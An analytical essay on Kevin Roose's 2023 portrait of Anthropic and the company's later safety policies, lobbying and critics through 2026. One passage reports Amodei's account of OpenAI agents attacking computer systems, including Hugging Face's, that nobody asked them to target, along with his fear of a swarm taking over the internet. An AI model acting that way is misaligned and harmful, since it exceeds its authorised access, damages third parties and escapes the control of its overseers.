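In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). The same month it proposed that governments should be able to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). It did not offer to stop alone, arguing that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

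In his September essay, Amodei went further and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

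Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said explicitly that none of this meant halting training.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf was willing to assume Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself and to trusting one of its leaders with so much power.

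The doubts grew in October, when Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gave the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

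Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language and left out some things it would eventually like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is understood to be asking for what is in it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he judged the draft stronger than the rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Anthropic later called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The company's own draft included only a narrow power to block models, though the episode doesn't prove that the June proposals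 were insincere.

### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Some critics think Anthropic has made the danger worse. Its founders include people who built GPT-3 and worked out the scaling laws, which gave companies a reason to build bigger models. They went on to create another well-funded competitor, and each strong Claude model gave Anthropic's rivals a reason to hurry. A commenter on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* thought it fair to call the work on GPT-3 a failure of judgement and a bad sign about Amodei's commitment to alignment. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

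Later that month, just before Anthropic sold its shares, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The statement also accused it of "quietly" weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The signatories included Judea Pearl, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them. Some other signatories run AI businesses, so not all of them were impartial. Anthropic announced and explained the February change, so "quietly" is unfair in that case, but the change did weaken the pledge.

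The company's defence starts from the claim that the race would have happened anyway. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* sets out the argument that OpenAI already meant to go as fast as it could, so another competitor gave it no extra motive, and that Anthropic might even draw investors and customers away from OpenAI.

Amodei has since conceded part of the criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admitted that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that the company had made many mistakes, but maintained that its example had improved the whole industry by more than enough to compensate. In October he had replied to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, as *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports. For instance, the company had its Mythos-class models in February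 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He thought this delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will give up some advantage for safety. They can't show whether the company sped up the race overall, because nobody can observe what the other companies would have done without it.

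On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic chose to delay even though no rival had agreed to do the same and it had given up its promise to halt alone nine months earlier.

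*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause is modest compared with the company's own pace. If Anthropic really is working twice as fast as last year, even a complete six-week stop would leave it doing about 92 weeks' worth of last year's work in twelve months. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares jumped on the news, so the delay was not much of a test of whether the company would accept a serious loss.

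Amodei still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This makes his disagreement with Liang clearer than it was in 2023. Liang thought a developer should stop once it believed the risk was truly existential, while Amodei would stop only if he believed careful work could not reduce that risk.

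### The safety race

Ben Mann, a co-founder, described the competition to Roose more hopefully. He wanted one company to claim that its model was the safest, and another to answer that its own was safer still. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In his November essay, he wrote that he encourages this when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, by asking them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

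There is better evidence than that anecdote. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy, and GovAI traces AI laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to such frameworks. But companies can also copy a retreat. After February 2026, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

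*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the written frameworks of 12 companies. It scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups, and a company's risk culture counted as part of governance.

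| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

Anthropic ranked first, but narrowly and with a low score. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Stelling and colleagues stress that they graded companies' written policies, not their conduct, and that a company could run a promised process badly. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to halt.

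Governance was Anthropic's best category. Its 2026 policy lets staff report breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. The employees who shared their fears with Roose were talking to a reporter the company had invited. These rules are meant to cover the harder case, in which an employee accuses the company itself.

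## How the portrait was judged

Towards the end of his visit, Roose began to think that "maybe tech could use a little more doomerism". He wondered how many of the previous decade's problems, such as election interference and online extremism, the industry could have avoided if earlier founders had worried about their inventions as much as Anthropic's staff did. He concluded that some fear now might prevent much pain later.

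Roose's comparison with the founders of social networks supports him only in part. Fear might have led those founders to look for harms they had not expected. But some of those harms went on for years after journalists and researchers had pointed them out, while the companies still had commercial reasons to carry on. Anthropic's staff already expected trouble, so their fear would help only if it stopped the company from doing something profitable. In July 2023, the main evidence that it had was the story of the two delayed releases.

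### The first reactions

The article drew few published responses, most of them very short. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, praised it. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who studies AI ethics, summed up her reaction as "cognitive dissonance overload", presumably referring to people who build a technology they say might destroy humanity. Dare Obasanjo, a commentator on the technology industry, was scornful.

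Someone who summarised the article for other effective altruists thought it came across as positive about Anthropic overall. Mowshowitz gave it one line in a long weekly roundup of AI news and wrote far more about Claude 2's test results. Willison (2023) reposted, without comment, a short passage in which Roose compares himself to a food writer who is sent to cover a fashionable restaurant and finds that the kitchen staff only want to talk about food poisoning.

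There seem to be no full-length reviews or scholarly studies of the article, and a handful of remarks isn't enough to establish what the newspaper's readers generally thought. Roose and Kasirzadeh seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from the same facts. He found the builders' fear reassuring, while she was struck by the contradiction. Which of them was right depends on whether fear restrains people who have already decided to build, and that is difficult to observe from inside an office.

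### What an invited reporter can find out

Embedded reporting, in which a journalist spends days or weeks inside an organisation with its permission, is a good way to learn the mood of a place. Staff can prepare for a one-hour interview, but 160 people would struggle to keep pretending through several weeks of meetings and lunches. A memoir by Vendrov, a former employee with no need to please a visitor, describes similar conversations. An embedded reporter can also record what people say they believe and notice who is connected to whom. Outsiders can then check some of those connections, as they can with Anthropic's early investors.

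As Roose admitted, a visitor cannot easily judge whether a safety method works. It is also hard for him to establish that fear changed a decision, because he would need records of what the managers considered and what they expected a delay to cost. The most informative cases are those in which safety and profit conflict. Anthropic later faced some of these. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to halt, but that November it postponed training a new model.

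Anthropic's invitation gave the company some influence over what Roose saw and whom he met, but the article was not disguised publicity. Roose printed a good deal that Anthropic can't have liked, including the leaked fund-raising plan, Percy Liang's criticism and Bankman-Fried's investment. He called Claude preachy and rejected one of Amodei's arguments. He also described effective altruism unflatteringly, as very logical people talking themselves into treating their own values as plain fact.

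However, much of this critical material came from outside Anthropic or from Roose's own judgement. The employees he met come across as anxious, candid and conscientious. An employee who thought the company was not living up to its principles would have had little reason to say so to a guest of the management. The invitation may therefore have affected what Roose heard more than what he was willing to print.

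### Other portraits of the company

Matthews published his own portrait of Anthropic in Vox the same month. Two longer-established magazines followed in early 2026, when the company was many times larger. In The Atlantic, Matteo Wong described a company caught between pressure to be safe and rigorous and pressure to be fast and commercially successful, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic positions itself as the AI sector's superego*. On human extinction, Wong was hearing that "things are moving uncomfortably fast." Wong found much the same unease as Roose had two and a half years earlier, which makes it less likely that Roose caught the staff in an unusual month or exaggerated their mood.

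Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker had much more time. He spent seven or eight months reporting on Anthropic and interviewed employees at length, according to *Can Anthropic Control What It's Building?*, StationLM's summary of a discussion of his work. One of his subjects was Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs tried to automate a vending machine business. An experiment like this lets a reporter observe whether the system runs the business sensibly, as well as how the staff feel, but it can't show how the same system would behave with more power or in a different setting.

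The New York Times took another approach in November 2026 with a profile of Amodei, who declined to be interviewed. 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of the profile, reports that the newspaper spoke to his classmates, teachers, friends and colleagues instead. Former colleagues called him energetic and extremely stubborn. After an argument he sometimes went to the office library and watched YouTube videos to calm down. A friend from his student days remembered him seriously discussing how many chickens' lives were worth one human life. His school physics teacher recalled that he was so anxious about exams, even when he did well, that the teacher had to keep telling him to relax.

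These memories bear on what Roose found in 2023. If Amodei was a worrier long before he had an AI company, he is less likely to have invented his anxiety to sell chatbots. But the same history makes his anxiety weaker evidence about AI, since a person who worries about everything will worry about his models whether or not they are dangerous. Amodei refused to be interviewed for the profile, so Anthropic gave up the chance to have him explain himself there, but the newspaper heard from people whom the company had not chosen.

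### Is Roose too trusting?

Several critics have accused Roose of believing too much of what AI companies tell him. They wrote about his later work or his career in general, and none discussed the Anthropic portrait.

In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*, Marcus (2025), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected mainly to an essay by Roose about using AI to write software. Roose, who had never written a line of code, had used AI tools to build small apps, including one that suggested lunches from a photograph of his fridge. Marcus pointed out that similar programs were already online, so the tools might have been repeating what they had learned in training. He thought that the newspaper should have made Roose consult experts, and that much of Roose's work felt like marketing for big technology companies. He also complained that Roose and his co-host,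 Casey Newton, had accepted nearly everything Amodei said in an interview on Hard Fork that February.

Later events have counted against Marcus's doubts about AI's abilities. About a year and a half after he suggested that AI might only be repeating existing code, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, whose answer they could not have copied from such code. His complaint about the interview is separate, since an interviewer who is right that AI will be powerful can still fail to ask a chief executive hard questions about his company. That complaint applies less to the 2023 portrait, because Roose put the charge of hypocrisy to Amodei directly and printed his own doubts about the reply.

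In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), the technology critic Max Read argued more generally that reporters should keep some distance from the AI industry's ideas. Roose had recently written that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand". Read accepted that people in the industry talk about AGI this way, but said that the term has no agreed, measurable definition and that journalists who announce that AGI is near help the companies raise money. He added that journalists could drop the term without denying that AI is powerful.

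Roose could hardly have left AGI out of the 2023 article, since the people he was describing thought about it constantly, and he reported Kaplan's definition of it alongside Kaplan's forecast. The end of the article comes closest to what Read had in mind, because there Roose went from describing the staff's fear to recommending it to the rest of the industry.

Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* is far more hostile. It notes that Roose had earlier been enthusiastic about cryptocurrency, and suggests that he attaches himself to whichever rich and powerful people he expects to win. It calls this a suspicion and offers little evidence about his motives beyond his choice of subjects. Anthropic would also have been an odd choice in 2023 for someone who only backed winners, although it has since become one. The more ordinary incentive the piece mentions, access to people who don't usually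 talk to the press, deserves more attention. Roose kept interviewing Amodei after 2023 and later wrote a book that drew on sources inside Anthropic. A reporter in that position has reason to stay on good terms with the company even if nobody asks him to.

In the remark on the social network Bluesky that provoked the Defector piece, Roose answered his critics by saying that "you can't be a serious critic" while "in denial about how useful it is." This would be a fair reply to someone who thinks AI is useless, but it doesn't answer Read, who said that AI could be powerful and that reporters should still choose their words more carefully.

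### Are the warnings advertising?

Roose himself raised a second dispute in the article, and it also extends well beyond the article. He reported that some sceptics thought AI companies were exaggerating the danger as back-door marketing, and joked that anyone would be tempted to try a chatbot powerful enough to wipe out humanity.

Newport, a computer scientist, called the practice "doom trolling" in his June 2026 essay *Dear AI Companies*. He had just made the same case in a New York Times opinion piece. He was responding to an Anthropic report about AI that could improve itself beyond human control. He asked readers to imagine Ford warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, then explaining that it could do nothing while less cautious manufacturers existed.

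Newport concludes that the companies are behaving monstrously whether or not they really believe their products could cause such harm. If they do, he argues, they must stop at once and do everything they can to stop the others. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The first branch assumes that a company would make the world safer by stopping, which Amodei had disputed when he spoke to Roose. Someone may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that a careful company can reduce the danger by taking part, even if that belief is mistaken or self-serving. A reader who commented on the essay gave another reason to doubt that the choice is so simple. Fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks and carried on, so companies can believe in a danger and keep causing it for profit. Another commenter pointed out in reply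 that AI companies publicise the danger, while the oil companies hid it.

In the Ford comparison, customers who are warned that a truck may catch fire learn that it is badly made, but customers who are warned that an AI system may become uncontrollable also learn that it is very capable, so the warning might attract some of the people it frightens. No one knows how many customers AI companies have gained this way, and the warnings are not reliable publicity. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Jacob Coxon's resignation that September had spread so widely when so many earlier warnings had not.

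Coxon's statement is hard to explain as part of an advertising campaign. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. In the statement, which Solnit (2026) quotes in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and insisted that "this is not a marketing stunt." He said that executives and senior researchers moderated their language in the press, but added, "I hear the same people express fear privately." Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had also gone public when he left the company in February 2026.

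Both men gave up jobs at one of the most sought-after employers, and Coxon's accusation could only embarrass the company. Solnit reports that some people still suspected a publicity stunt, which she took as a sign of how little the public trusts the industry. The resignations are good evidence that these two employees meant what they said. They are weaker evidence that the executives who stayed are sincere, and they are no evidence that the feared catastrophe will happen.

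Better evidence about Amodei comes from a private email he wrote to colleagues at OpenAI in December 2017, when he had no company or chatbot to advertise. He objected to a proposal to raise money from national governments by offering them rights to OpenAI's future AGI. He warned that it would worsen an arms race, according to *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's Chinese summary of Roose's later reporting for The Atlantic.

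Anthropic can profit from its fears about AI even if they are sincere. It attracted researchers and investors who were worried about AI, and its reputation for caution helps it with customers who don't want a chatbot to embarrass them. The Chinese business site TMTPost reported that on 19 November 2026 the company's shares rose from an offering price of $83 to close at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.27 trillion and each of the seven founders' holdings at more than $20 billion. These sums don't show that the founders were insincere in 2023, but they do give them a strong incentive to believe arguments for continuing their work, and such an incentive can influence people without their noticing.

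Other critics were more concerned with politics than with selling chatbots. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argued that letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it is a more immediate danger than the apocalypse they describe. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that talk of apocalypse or redemption distracts from data centres and military AI while executives grow rich. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, by contrast, wanted the public to be afraid and governments to regulate aggressively.

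Stoller's charge is better supported than the charge of advertising, as the leak of Anthropic's draft bill showed a month later. But Futrelle's position shows that fear does not necessarily help the companies, since a frightened public may demand stricter rules than any company would write for itself.

### Roose's return to the subject

Roose has since left The New York Times. In autumn 2026 he published *The AGI Chronicles*, a book about the race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Atlantic ran an excerpt that September about Anthropic's founders' break with OpenAI. According to Roose's website, the book draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at the three companies. The publisher's description on NetGalley also lists unpublished company documents as a source.

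The claim that Roose had "unprecedented access" comes from the book's publicity, reproduced by the bookseller Booktopia, which also raises the number of interviews to "hundreds". Roose's website mentions starred reviews from Publishers Weekly and Kirkus. The one-line summary in Kirkus's review, *THE AGI CHRONICLES*, calls the book a record of "the strangest decade in our history" but does not assess his access. For readers of the 2023 article, the more important change is that Roose now had sources at rival companies, who could contradict what Anthropic's people told him.

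In 2023 Roose attributed the founders' departure from OpenAI to worries that the company had become too commercial. 龙's summary of the excerpt gives a less tidy account, in which Amodei had also come to regard Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as an untrustworthy manipulator. One of Amodei's conditions for staying was that the safety team could veto product releases, and he expected Altman to refuse. Amodei's habit of ending arguments by appealing to safety irritated former colleagues. OpenAI disputes part of this history and says it never considered selling AGI to any country.

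When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, the two sides agreed not to disparage each other in public. This may help explain why the Amodeis were so diplomatic about the split in 2022, and why Roose heard a milder version in 2023. If so, several weeks of access were not enough for him to uncover a central part of the company's history, because the people who knew it had promised to keep quiet.

Roose noticed in 2023 that a history of the Manhattan Project was popular in the office. According to VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, a summary of Roose's view of three AI executives, Amodei used to give every new employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, so the book's popularity was partly the chief executive's doing. This casts some doubt on Kaplan's statement to Roose that nobody had set out to create the gloomy mood, although giving people a book can't by itself make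 them frightened.

Some employees had compared themselves to Oppenheimer, but Amodei's hero is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard urged other physicists to keep their work secret, then helped persuade the American government to build a bomb before Nazi Germany did, and later tried to restrain its use. The comparison suits a man who builds powerful AI while asking the industry to slow down. It is also a warning to him, because the German bomb programme turned out to be far behind.

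Roose contrasts the Anthropic he visited in the summer of 2023 with the one he saw in the winter of 2025. Amodei had imagined a laboratory of about 50 people. By Roose's first visit it had 160 employees, who ate vegan sandwiches and had built a throne out of empty drinks cans. Two years later it had thousands, in a high-rise with a dozen or so guards at the entrance. Even employees needed special permission to enter the floor where the company trained new versions of Claude.

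The worry remained after the move. Daniela Amodei told Roose that the company's success was frightening because it could disappear at any time, and that she and her colleagues wondered whether they might accidentally make things worse. Roose sounded less reassured than he had in 2023. Speaking to CBS News about AI in October 2026, he said, "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths."
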